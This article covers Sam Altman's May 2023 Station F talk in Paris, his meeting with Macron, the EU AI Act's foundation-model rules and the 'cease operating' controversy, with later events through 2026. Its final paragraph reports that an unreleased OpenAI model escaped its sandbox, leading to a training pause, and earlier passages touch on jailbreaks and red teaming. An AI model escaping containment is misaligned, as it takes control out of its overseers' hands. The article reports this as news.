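# Sam Altman at Station F, Paris, during the EU AI Act talks (May 2023)

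## The visit, the meeting with Macron and the draft law

On 26 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, took questions from an audience at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. He was partway through a tour of several continents, speaking to the public and meeting heads of government. The European Union was then negotiating the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence, which it adopted in 2024. On 24 May Altman had said in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but on the morning of the Paris event he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

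OpenAI was known for ChatGPT, a chatbot it had released on 30 November 2022. Six months later, ChatGPT had 200 million users, according to Worldcrunch. GPT-4, the company's most capable public model, was ten weeks old. Station F is a former rail freight depot in the 13th arrondissement with room for about a thousand startups. President Emmanuel Macron opened it in 2017. Its director, Roxanne Varza, asked Altman the first questions after an introduction by the French digital ministry, according to *Q&A with OpenAI's Sam Altman at Station F*, an audience member's same-day notes (clementc, 2023).

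Altman arrived in Europe as a public advocate of regulation. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman had asked lawmakers to regulate systems like his own when he testified before the US Senate on 16 May. His main proposal was to require developers to obtain a licence before building or releasing the most capable models, and to let the licensing agency revoke it. His view of the particular rules Europe was drafting remained unclear.

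### The tour and its dates

Accounts of why he was travelling differ. In *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*, a transcript of the Station F session by another audience member, adnanelhb (2023), Altman said he wanted to get out of the "Bay Area tech bubble" and hear how people used the technology and what worried them. Quartz interpreted his many photographs with presidents and prime ministers as a sign that he meant to shape the debate on regulation. He also had a commercial purpose. *Digital*, a Business Solutions Atlantic France page promoting that region to investors, listed Spain, France, Poland, Germany and the United Kingdom as countries where he discussed both AI rules and a possible European office. These purposes are compatible, since a company looking for an office site has reason to ask about the local law.

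The European leg ran alongside the Parliament's work on the Act:

| Date (2023) | Altman | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | | Two Parliament committees adopt their text |
| 16 May | Testifies before the US Senate | |
| 22 May | | The committees table their report for the full Parliament |
| 23 May | Meets Macron at the Elysée Palace | |
| 24 May | Speaks at University College London; "cease operating" remark | |
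| 25 May | Visits Munich | |
| 26 May | Writes that OpenAI has no plans to leave; speaks at Station F | |
| 1 June | Date announced for a meeting with Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission | |
| 14 June | | The full Parliament adopts its position |

Most of these dates are well documented. Tech Monitor (2023) printed an AFP photograph of Altman and Macron with the date 23 May in its caption. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, described the packed London appearance, with protesters, on the day it took place, 24 May. For the Paris event, the two audience records agree with the AFP picture in the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT boss Sam Altman says artificial intelligence won’t spark mass jobs extinction*. Munich is the least well documented stop because the investment page names Germany but gives no day.

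Two reports conflict with this sequence. The French newsletter cafetech, in *OpenAI menace l'Europe... et fait marche arrière*, dates Altman's backing down to the day after his London remark, which would be 25 May, a day too early. Quartz placed the von der Leyen meeting in May, as part of a European tour "last month". Meijer, in *EU’s von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday*, got the date from a Commission spokesperson two days before the meeting, and that Thursday was 1 June. The spokesperson is the better authority, since Quartz was summarising a long trip in one sentence, though Quartz does confirm that the meeting took place.

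### The meeting at the Elysée

No minutes of the conversation between Altman and Macron are public. The record consists of an agenda the palace announced beforehand, some press reports and a sentence from Altman three days later.

On the day of the meeting, the Elysée told Reuters reporters Rose and Hummel that Macron and Altman would discuss the place of France and Europe in the global AI race, "the next steps in the journey of OpenAI" and how to regulate AI. The palace said regulation should reconcile ethical requirements and the protection of users and democracy with innovation in the sector. *France's Macron to host meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman in Paris*, a shorter Reuters item, added that the talks would cover both European and international rules.

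It is less certain who else attended. Tech Monitor described the pair meeting in Macron's gold-panelled office. Worldcrunch wrote that the president "and the Minister of Economy", then Bruno Le Maire, received Altman in Paris, but didn't specify whether this was one meeting or two. At Station F, Altman mentioned something "the minister said" about the talks, but he was referring to the introductory speech there, so the remark doesn't show that any minister attended the meeting on 23 May.

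Varza asked Altman about the meeting at the start of the session. In adnanelhb's transcript, he replied that it had gone well and that they had discussed "how to get the balance right" between safeguards on AI and room for it to grow, and what France could do to play a central part in its success. Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman shares his optimistic view of our AI future* (2023), which preserves a TechCrunch report, has almost the same words, so the quotation is reliable. The TechCrunch reporter also wrote that the discussion "mostly revolved around regulation", which is a little stronger than Altman's account, since half of his sentence was about France's prospects.

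His answer closely matches the palace's agenda, which is some evidence that the meeting kept to it. It is weak evidence about anything more specific, because a person can favour "balance" while wanting the Parliament's new duties tightened, softened or removed. Neither side has described any discussion of a particular clause, and both had reasons to keep the account friendly. Macron had campaigned on making France a "startup nation" and had received Elon Musk earlier the same month. Altman was looking for a country for a European headquarters, according to Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI*.

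### The draft law in May 2023

An EU law begins as a proposal from the Commission, the Union's executive. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected Parliament each settle their own version. Negotiators for all three institutions then work out a single text in final talks called the trilogue. The Commission presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Parliament's committees for the internal market and for civil liberties agreed their text only on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, and tabled their report on 22 May (European Parliament, 2023, procedure summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). When Altman visited the Elysée the next day, the trilogue had not begun and the Act was not yet legally binding.

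The draft law classified AI systems by the risk their use posed. It would ban some practices outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or status. It would allow high-risk systems only under strict requirements such as documentation, traceability and human oversight. An annex listed the high-risk areas, including hiring, education and policing. Some other systems, including chatbots, would face only a requirement to be transparent with users, and the many remaining systems would face almost no requirements.

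The committees changed several of these categories. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, lists new bans on predictive policing, on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and on real-time biometric identification in public places. Members also expanded the high-risk list to include systems meant to influence voters and the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users. But they narrowed the high-risk category by requiring that a system in a listed area pose a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, as the law firm Covington explained on its blog, Inside Privacy (2023). A provider that thought its system did not pose such a risk would have to notify the regulator, and would risk a penalty if it put the system into use and was wrong.

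Classifying AI systems by use works badly for a product with no set use, such as a model that can both write birthday poems and rank job applicants. EU lawmakers tried three ways of dealing with this problem in the six months before Altman's visit.

The Council postponed the details. Its text dealt with general-purpose AI systems, which people can put to many uses, when they become part of a high-risk system. The high-risk rules would not apply to them directly. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explained that a later implementing act, a detailed regulation that the Commission can issue under an existing law, would set out how the rules should apply, after a detailed impact assessment. The Council adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have influenced it much.

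In February 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members steering the Act through the Parliament, proposed a draft that classified as high-risk any AI-generated text that a reader could mistake for human writing (PYMNTS, *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*). That would have covered most of what ChatGPT produces.

By May they had dropped that approach for a separate set of duties on what the Parliament called foundation models. The committees defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. GPT-4 fits this definition. The Parliament's term applied to models, whereas the Council's applied to systems. ChatGPT is a system, a finished product, and GPT-4 is the model inside it, which other companies also build on. A duty on the model therefore falls on OpenAI, however many products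 other firms make with it.

### Article 28b

Article 28b set out the new duties. Its full wording appears in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the text the plenary adopted on 14 June. Covington's quotations from the May version match that text almost word for word, so it is a fair guide to the draft under discussion during the visit.

Before putting a foundation model on the EU market, its provider had to demonstrate "the identification, the reduction and mitigation of reasonably foreseeable risks". The article names risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It suggests bringing in independent experts, and it obliges the provider to document whatever risks remain. The provider also had to:

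- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity over the model's whole life;
- work to reduce energy use and waste, once the relevant standards existed;
- write documentation and instructions good enough for other companies building on the model to meet their own obligations, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
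- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which power systems that produce text, images, audio or video, had three more duties. They had to meet a transparency requirement, which the Parliament's press office summarised as disclosing that AI had generated the content. The article itself only refers to Article 52(1), the rule that people must be told when they are dealing with a machine. Providers also had to train and design the model with "adequate safeguards against the generation of content in breach of Union law", and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. All of this applied to open-source developers too. The press release announced an exemption for open-source components, but the first paragraph of Article 28b expressly includes models under free and open-source licences.

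Much of this resembles the regime for high-risk systems, whose providers also had to keep documentation, run a quality management system and register. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | High-risk systems | Foundation models under Article 28b |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The use: a listed area and a significant risk of harm | The model itself, whatever its use |
| Before release | Formal conformity assessment, EU declaration of conformity, CE marking | The provider ensures that it meets the article's requirements; no conformity assessment or CE marking |
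| Operating logs | Provider keeps them for at least six months | No such duty |
| Human oversight | The organisation using the system assigns competent, trained people | No such duty |
| Breach of the rules | Provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the authorities | No procedure of its own in the article |

On paper, the rules for foundation models were lighter than those for high-risk systems, but they were harder to avoid. A company could stay out of the high-risk class by keeping its product away from the listed uses, whereas OpenAI could keep GPT-4 outside Article 28b only by not offering it in the EU. The article also used terms such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficiently detailed", which technical standards and benchmarks would have to define later. A provider reading it in May 2023 could therefore tell what kinds of requirements it would face,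 but not how strict they would be.

Both regimes applied when someone built a foundation model into a high-risk product. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, read the committees' text as keeping foundation models out of the high-risk class unless a high-risk system directly integrated them. Under Article 28, the model's provider would then have to give the builder the technical documentation, access and assistance needed to comply. If a recruitment firm used GPT-4 to screen applicants, the firm would be responsible for the screening system as its provider, and OpenAI would have to give it that help as well as meet its own duties under Article 28b.

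All of this could still change. The full Parliament endorsed the approach on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. That opened the way to the trilogue, where negotiators would have to reconcile Article 28b with the Council's plan for an implementing act. Lawmakers hoped to finish before the end of 2023. Altman's two most prominent European meetings were with Macron, whose government had a vote in the Council, and von der Leyen, who headed the Commission, so both had a say in the outcome.

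Within weeks the French government was openly unhappy with the Parliament's text. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called the Parliament's position "excessive", Tech Monitor reported, and in June Macron warned against a Europe that invested less than the United States and China while regulating more. Barrot wanted Europe to build its own generative models so that it wouldn't depend on foreign ones, and Le Maire feared that Europe would end up regulating American technologies instead of owning any. These reasons suggest that the ministers were motivated by concern about reliance on foreign technology, of which OpenAI's models were the leading example, rather than by Altman's influence.

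## Press reports of the London remark and its retraction

Altman made his best-known comment on the AI Act to reporters at University College London on 24 May. The technology writer Azeem Azhar interviewed him on stage there, and three more speakers then joined them for a panel, according to *Is AI a cause for concern?*, a short account of the event. Kahn, who was there for Fortune, described standing in a "tight scrum" around Altman after the talk. Perrigo (2023) was the first to publish the "cease operating" remark, in Time magazine's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, and placed it "on the sidelines" of the panel. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* reports that he was speaking to "attendees". Its quotation is identical to Perrigo's, so ITPro probably took it from Time and got the setting wrong.

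Altman's comments on stage were more general. According to AP, he told the audience that the "right answer" probably lay somewhere between the traditional European and British approach and the American one. He also warned against overregulating before anyone knew "what shape the technology is going to be". He did not mention leaving Europe in the stage remarks that AP or Perrigo printed.

### The wording in three reports

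Reuters (2023) carried its own quotations about three hours after Time. The Financial Times followed on 25 May with an article by Richard Waters, Javier Espinoza and Madhumita Murgia, which Google News lists under the title *OpenAI warns over split with Europe as regulation advances*. Other outlets repeated its main quotation, among them SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023) and The Verge, whose text downes.ca reproduces. All the words in this table come from Altman's exchanges with reporters:

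| Report | On leaving the EU | On the draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Time, 24 May (Perrigo) | "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" | "not inherently flawed", but "the subtle details here really matter" |
| Reuters, 24 May | No direct quotation; the agency wrote that OpenAI "might consider leaving Europe" if it could not comply | "would be over-regulating", but "we have heard it's going to get pulled back" |
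| Financial Times, 25 May (via SiliconANGLE and downes.ca) | "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating" | "many concerns"; "The details really matter" |

Time and the Financial Times agree on the substance and on the words "cease operating", so there is little doubt that Altman said them. He may have made the point twice, or the reporters may have transcribed one answer differently. Another version, "we will cease operations", appears in DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) and Bernama's *OpenAI boss urges EU to be ‘proactive’ with AI regulation* (2023). Both outlets credit the Financial Times and used copy from the German agency dpa, so this is most likely the Financial Times quotation translated into German and back.

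### The remark as an argument

Perrigo's report gives the most context. Altman told him that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording and that they centred on the high-risk category. He said the company would try to meet the requirements, "but there are technical limits to what's possible". His position amounts to a conditional argument:

1. The draft may class models such as GPT-4 as high-risk.
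2. Some of the duties on high-risk systems may be technically impossible for OpenAI to meet.
3. OpenAI will try to meet them.
4. If it cannot, it will stop operating in the EU.

The last step made headlines, but it is the least controversial, because a company that can't meet a market's legal requirements can't lawfully sell there. Altman left out one alternative, which is to offer Europeans a different or more limited product.

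The first two steps are more open to dispute. The February draft would have made most of ChatGPT's output high-risk, but the committees had dropped that approach by May. Altman may have had the older text in mind or feared that the trilogue would bring the idea back. Perrigo wrote only that the current wording "may" require the designation. On the second step, in the three reports Altman did not name any duty that OpenAI would be unable to meet, so nobody could check the claim from the press coverage.

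Altman also told Reuters that he expected the draft to change, but he did not say who had told him it would be "pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean that lawmakers would withdraw the draft. That is unlikely, because he then told Reuters that "they are still talking about it" and that lawmakers could, for example, change the definition of general purpose AI systems. He evidently expected a softer law and, if so, also thought it fairly unlikely that OpenAI would have to leave. But he was also telling lawmakers, through an international news agency, which part of the law he would like them to change.

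### The replies

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied on Twitter on 25 May that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". He accused Altman of claiming that Europe was holding up the rollout of generative AI "by crafting a clear framework". None of the quotations in the three reports contains that claim. AP reported that Breton linked to the Financial Times article, and AFP also said he was replying to that article, not Time's earlier one. The sentence AP quoted from the Financial Times includes Altman's condition and his promise to try, but not the "technical limits" or his concession that the law was "not inherently flawed".

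In the same tweet, which SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023) quoted at greater length, Breton promoted his "AI Pact", a voluntary scheme to help companies prepare for the Act before it applied. According to DW, he also told Reuters that the rules protected citizens and that "this cannot be bargained". He presumably meant that the Commission would not bargain with companies, since the EU institutions still had to negotiate the Act in the trilogue.

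Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) collected replies from members of the European Parliament for Reuters. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act, rejected Altman's forecast: "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon." He invited Altman to Parliament to explain his concerns and hear lawmakers' views. He said the new provisions were mainly about transparency, which he saw no reason for any company to shy away from. His reply did not fully address Altman's complaint, because he was defending the new duties on generative AI, such as disclosing copyrighted training data, whereas Altman had told Perrigo that he was worried about the high-risk category.

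Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that she and her colleagues "shouldn't let ourselves be blackmailed by American companies". If OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, she said, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". She agreed with Altman that a company unable to comply should not operate in the EU, but she blamed that possibility on the product rather than, as he did, on the drafting of the law.

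Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member who had also worked on the Act, suggested that Altman might be trying to push his agenda in individual countries. Lagodinsky expected some amendments but doubted that they would change "the overall trajectory". His suspicion was reasonable, because Altman had met the leaders of several member states that month and their governments would have a say through the Council. Lagodinsky offered no evidence of what Altman had asked the leaders for.

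Nils Rauer, a technology partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, doubted that OpenAI would ever leave the EU. He told Coulter and Mukherjee that the bloc was "economically too important", with close to 500 million people and an economy of 15 trillion euros. He also found it "no surprise" that Altman had spoken while lawmakers were still working on their proposals.

The stated condition for OpenAI leaving changed as reporters retold the remark. In the first Reuters story, OpenAI might consider leaving if it could not comply. A day later Coulter and Mukherjee wrote that Altman had "threatened" that it might leave if the EU "overregulated", and AFP wrote that it could leave if the EU "pushed ahead" with the Act. Leaving because a company can't obey a law is different from leaving because it finds the law excessive, or because the law exists at all. The reports don't show which version the members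 of Parliament were answering.

### The cancelled visit to Brussels

Citing two unnamed "sources familiar with the matter", Coulter and Mukherjee also reported that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels. OpenAI did not respond to their request for comment.

The evidence that he had planned to go is stronger. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour to Engage with Users* reproduced the list of cities he announced before the tour, which included Brussels, and Kahn wrote on 24 May that he would be meeting EU officials there. By 26 May, AP noted, Altman's own list of his European stops did not include Brussels. A change of plan is therefore credible even without the two sources, but its date and reason are unknown. He may have been avoiding the lawmakers he had criticised, or may have moved the trip, since TNW's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023) reported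 that he was due to meet von der Leyen in Brussels on 1 June.

Altman's absence stood out because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was in Europe the same week. AP reported that Pichai met Breton and the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act. Altman did tell Perrigo that he had discussed the Act with "E.U. regulators" on his tour, but neither of them identified the regulators.

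### The tweet and the remarks in Paris

On the morning of 26 May, Altman tweeted about a "very productive week of conversations" in Europe on how best to regulate AI. He wrote that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

Mukherjee and Coulter, in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, described Altman's retraction as "reversing a threat", and DW called it a "U-turn". Both descriptions go too far, because Altman took back the suggestion that OpenAI was considering leaving but didn't say it would stay whatever the final text required. A company can have no plans to leave a market and still expect to leave if it can't comply with the law there.

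He had not changed his view of the law itself either. At the Technical University of Munich on 25 May, the day before the tweet, he said that AI needed regulation and that "there is a version of the European AI Act that can be good", Bernama reported. He had told Perrigo much the same a day earlier, calling the law "not inherently flawed".

In response to the tweet, Van Sparrentak urged her colleagues to keep "standing firm" and added that "voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way". Lagodinsky was warmer, telling Reuters he was glad not to have to speak "the language of threats and ultimatums" and calling the Parliament "an ally for AI, not an enemy".

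Later that day in Paris, Altman spoke to a group of journalists on the sidelines of the event. Boyle and Benhamou (2023), in *OpenAI chief seeks to calm fears on job losses*, reported for AFP that he said the headlines were not fair, that he had no intention of leaving the EU and that OpenAI would probably open an office in Europe. They paraphrased all three statements, so his exact complaint about the headlines is not on record. The complaint had some basis, because the headlines announced a possible exit and his promise to try to comply came further down. However, Altman had raised the possibility of leaving himself.

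Altman was already looking for a European office before he retracted the London remark. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Altman in Europe to Scout Future Office* (2023), an interview from Warsaw on 23 May, he said that finding a location was "part of the goal of this trip". He wanted "a research and engineering office in Europe, not a regulatory one", and he supported Europe's effort to lead on regulating AI companies. After the Paris event he told Politico that OpenAI "really" needed an office in Europe. TNW and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Ramping Up His EU Charm Offensive* both quoted this and pointed out that the Act would require the company to have a presence in the EU. Meyer's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) reported in September that OpenAI had opened its first office outside the United States in London, which is not in the EU, and had then chosen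 Dublin.

### A threat or a plain statement

Gizmodo and Meyer treated the remark as a threat that Altman abandoned when it failed. The timing fits that reading, since the Parliament had not yet voted in plenary and the trilogue was still to come. Altman also told Reuters what he would like lawmakers to change. He chose to make the remark to reporters from large international outlets, and he had enough experience of the press to foresee the headlines. cafetech left open whether he had made a real threat or been misinterpreted, but argued that he called for regulation mainly to influence the rules, limit their reach and perhaps profit from them.

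The Decoder took the opposite view, that he was "just stating the obvious" in a way that people could hear as a threat. His wording supports this. He promised to try to comply, tied leaving to being unable to comply rather than to disliking the law, and conceded that the law was not fundamentally flawed. He had also spent the previous day looking for an office site, which is unlikely for someone preparing to leave, although someone making an empty threat might well do the same.

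The plain reading is more plausible because OpenAI had recently stopped operating in an EU country over a legal problem. In late March, two months before the London remark, the Italian privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing local users' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for a few weeks, SiliconANGLE reported, and restored it in late April after making changes to address the regulator's concerns, including a form for requesting the removal of personal information.

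Rauer's point about the size of the market is harder to interpret. If leaving would have cost OpenAI too much, the threat was not very credible, and lawmakers could ignore it, as they said they would. But in that case, Altman had reason to mention leaving only if he expected some benefit from it or a reporter had asked him directly.

Later events don't show which reading of the London remark is correct, because on either one OpenAI would have stayed once it found that it could comply. Altman and Breton met in June and agreed that they were aligned on regulation, according to The Japan Times (2023). In Berlin in February 2025, after the Act had passed, Altman promised that "we will comply with the law" (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back*).

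On balance, the plain reading fits Altman's words better, but he could have made a true conditional statement and also wanted it to worry his listeners. The press quotations can't show how far he intended that. They leave out his tone and the reporters' questions, and Perrigo's version has an ellipsis directly after "cease operating". If someone asked him what OpenAI would do if it could not comply, he gave the only lawful answer. If he brought up leaving unprompted, the case for a threat is much stronger.

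## The record of the Station F conversation

Neither OpenAI nor Station F appears to have published a recording of the session, so the record depends on people who were in the room. Two audience members posted long accounts. adnanelhb transcribed the conversation with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition tool, and published a selection of questions and answers sorted by topic. clementc, who signs as Clément Chastagnol, wrote up his notes the same day with his own comments. AFP and Bloomberg each quoted a few remarks.

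The transcript gives much more of each answer, but the notes cover more of the session. Chastagnol listed 32 questions and adnanelhb printed 23, all of which are also in the notes except Varza's question about Macron. The ten questions found only in the notes include one on regulatory capture and one on whether people will stop working. Press reports support at least two of these ten. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Says He Plans to Comply With EU Regulation* (2023) quotes Altman's aim of a "better, faster and cheaper model", which matches Chastagnol's summary of what OpenAI would do next, and the AFP report by Boyle and Benhamou has a fuller version of the answer on jobs. The gaps in the transcript therefore seem to result from selection. When the person who had asked about Snap wanted to reread the answer, adnanelhb added it.

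For Altman's exact words, the transcript is the better guide:

| Subject | adnanelhb's transcript | Chastagnol's notes | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with EU law | "We just want to make sure we're technically able to" | "we want to make sure the regulation works for us" | Bloomberg: "to make sure it is able to comply" |
| Licensing and safety standards | "make total sense" | "makes total sense, I'm ok with it" | Bloomberg: "makes total sense" |
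| What the models are for | "a reasoning engine, not a database" | "reasoning engines on databases" | |
| AI in journalism | Like giving each journalist "a team of 100 people" | "your journalists should use it to work better" | AFP: like giving a journalist 100 assistants |

In the first row, "works for us" sounds like a demand that the law suit OpenAI, whereas in both the transcript and Bloomberg's report, Altman talks about whether the company could comply. He most likely said what they report, because Chastagnol was summarising quickly and got the database remark nearly backwards.

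After Altman's promise to comply, the Whisper transcript reads "the conversations need to be productive", which sounds like a condition. Whisper may have misheard him, since he had said earlier in the session that the conversations "have been very productive". Bloomberg's quotation on licensing leaves out his aside that OpenAI might be hearing "a biased sample" of proposals, because people talk to the company about the ideas it is known for.

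### The answers on regulation

When Varza asked how regulation was going in Europe, Altman said he expected it to "get to a good place". He thought that clear rules would be good and that protecting people was important, and he said OpenAI intended to comply. He also expected the law to keep changing after its adoption. Altman pointed out that generative AI "was not a thing at all" when work on the Act started, and that where the risks lay was still "an open scientific question to some degree".

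Later someone in the audience asked about his remark that OpenAI might cease operating in the EU. He answered that the company planned to comply, liked Europe and wanted to offer its services there if it was technically able to. He had stated the same condition in London, but this time he did not say that OpenAI would cease operating in the EU if it could not meet it. The same person asked about new offices, and Altman replied, "probably not very many, and probably slowly". OpenAI opened its Paris office, its first in mainland Europe, on 14 November 2024, and Varza spoke at the launch (OpenAI's *Pioneering AI in Europe* (2025)).

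Altman gave his most informative answer when someone asked which two or three regulations he dreaded. He said that he was mostly hearing about licensing and safety standards, and that he was "very happy about it". He objected to requirements that a system meet a guarantee "100% of the time" or that nobody ever be able to jailbreak a model, which means prompting it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. He said OpenAI would respond to such a demand by admitting that it did not yet know how to meet it and explaining what it could do instead.

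These examples partly explain what he meant by the "technical limits" he had mentioned in London. They are also reasonable, because people can type anything into a chatbot and no developer can test every prompt. But the Parliament's draft did not ask for either guarantee. Article 28b required "adequate safeguards" against illegal content and "appropriate levels" of safety, which are loose enough terms to allow for a model that users occasionally jailbreak. Altman may have feared that standards bodies would later interpret these terms strictly, or he may have had another country's proposals in mind.

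The draft AI Act also did not include the licensing Altman praised. OpenAI would have had to register GPT-4 in an EU database, but would not have needed permission to release it. Altman had proposed licensing himself at a Senate hearing ten days earlier. He was asked about rules he dreaded, but he did not identify any clause of the AI Act that OpenAI would be unable to meet.

An audience member raised the accusation that OpenAI was pursuing regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interests. In Chastagnol's notes, Altman replies that the company deserves the scrutiny and wants to keep talking about safety. The notes record no denial, but they summarise the exchange in two lines and may have left one out. The suspicion has an obvious basis because applying for a licence takes money and staff, which OpenAI had and its smaller rivals often lacked. However,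 Altman wanted to require licences only for the most capable models, which few small companies could afford to build anyway.

The United States later adopted something close to Altman's idea. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process. Officials examined it before the public could use it. In 2023, Altman had wanted an agency that could also revoke a licence.

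### Global rules and the G7 summit in Evian

Another questioner doubted that anyone could regulate AI worldwide when so many models were spreading. Altman partly agreed, saying he thought it was impossible to stop the spread of "smaller and weaker models". He was content with that because he expected the benefits to be "orders of magnitude greater" than the harms. He wanted a "global regulatory framework" for the most powerful models, since they could do the most damage. He thought getting those models right would give society time to adapt before the "giant pack" of followers caught up. He hoped the world could avoid "the most grievous harms" by closely watching the systems "capable of superintelligence", meaning AI far more able than people.

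This plan delays the danger but doesn't remove it. If other developers do catch up, a capability that regulators supervise in one company's model will later appear in many models that nobody supervises. The delay helps only if people use it to build defences.

Three years later, Altman took the idea to heads of government. Quartz reported that Macron personally invited him to the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, Altman's first. At a working lunch there on 17 June 2026, he called for an "international forum" that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and help nations cooperate, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to excerpts released by OpenAI and quoted in The Star's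 *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). The press had no access to the lunch, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed the key remarks.

The forum he described in Evian would be weaker than the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. It could set standards and publish analysis, but he didn't say it could stop a release. Brookings urged the G7 to accept the executives' offer only with changes that would bring governments and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable. Opinions differ on how much support he won. Semafor reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, spoke of "a coalescing" of countries and businesses around the idea. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, told AP only that "the consensus was we need something".

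Two weeks later, in a Financial Times op-ed reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed that the forum be "US-led" and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Presumably those that broke the rules would lose access, which would give the forum a means of pressure. He argued that no single country should dominate AI, but his plan would give the US the leading role. Europeans had reason to be wary of that, because days before the summit the US government had barred foreign nationals from using the newest models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Macron called that decision "strictly nationalist".

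### Finding risks by releasing models

Varza asked what the world would look like if AI went very wrong. "Pick your favorite sci-fi book," Altman replied. He mentioned disinformation, election interference and mass hacking, then said he sensed the audience was more interested in the benefits.

When someone asked Altman for the three main dangers of AI, he declined to name them and said that anyone who claimed to know them with certainty was "naive at best". He did mention "the obvious risks, computer security and bioterror". He gave two examples of how hard the dangers are to judge. Medical advice sounds very risky, but allowing some of it might save many lives. A virtual friend such as the chatbot Replika sounds harmless to some people, but AI's power to persuade might turn out to be its biggest danger. These examples also count against a law that lists high-risk uses in advance, as the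 AI Act does, although he didn't say so.

Altman's remedy was a "very tight feedback loop" between developers and the public. Asked about jailbreaks, he said that OpenAI released its systems partly "to discover what the actual safety issues are in practice". He said the company had found new jailbreaks and subtler problems, while some of the dangers it had prepared for had not proved serious.

A journalist objected that this left civil society trying to limit the damage after companies had launched their products, and asked for safety measures built in before launch. Altman answered that OpenAI had spent eight months making GPT-4 safe after training it. The work included external audits and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, while outsiders who had heard about the model pressed for its release. He said that later models might take even longer and that the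 standard for releasing them would rise. Both audience records include the eight months.

Releasing a model is a good way to find harms that are small enough to notice and correct, but it can't work for an existential harm, because nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Altman's answer was to test more powerful models for longer and to regulate the frontier. But testers mostly find the problems they think to look for, and he had said that nobody could confidently predict the most serious ones. His position therefore depends on dangers growing gradually, so that each one appears in a mild form in a released model before a later model has it in a severe form. This is plausible for persuasion, but less plausible for an ability that arrives suddenly or a model that does damage before its release. He also didn't say at what point OpenAI would consider a model too dangerous to learn about by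 releasing it.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August, cited a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. Public feedback could not have caught the escape, because the public didn't have the model. But the pause fits Altman's promise in Paris that OpenAI would become more cautious as its models became more powerful.

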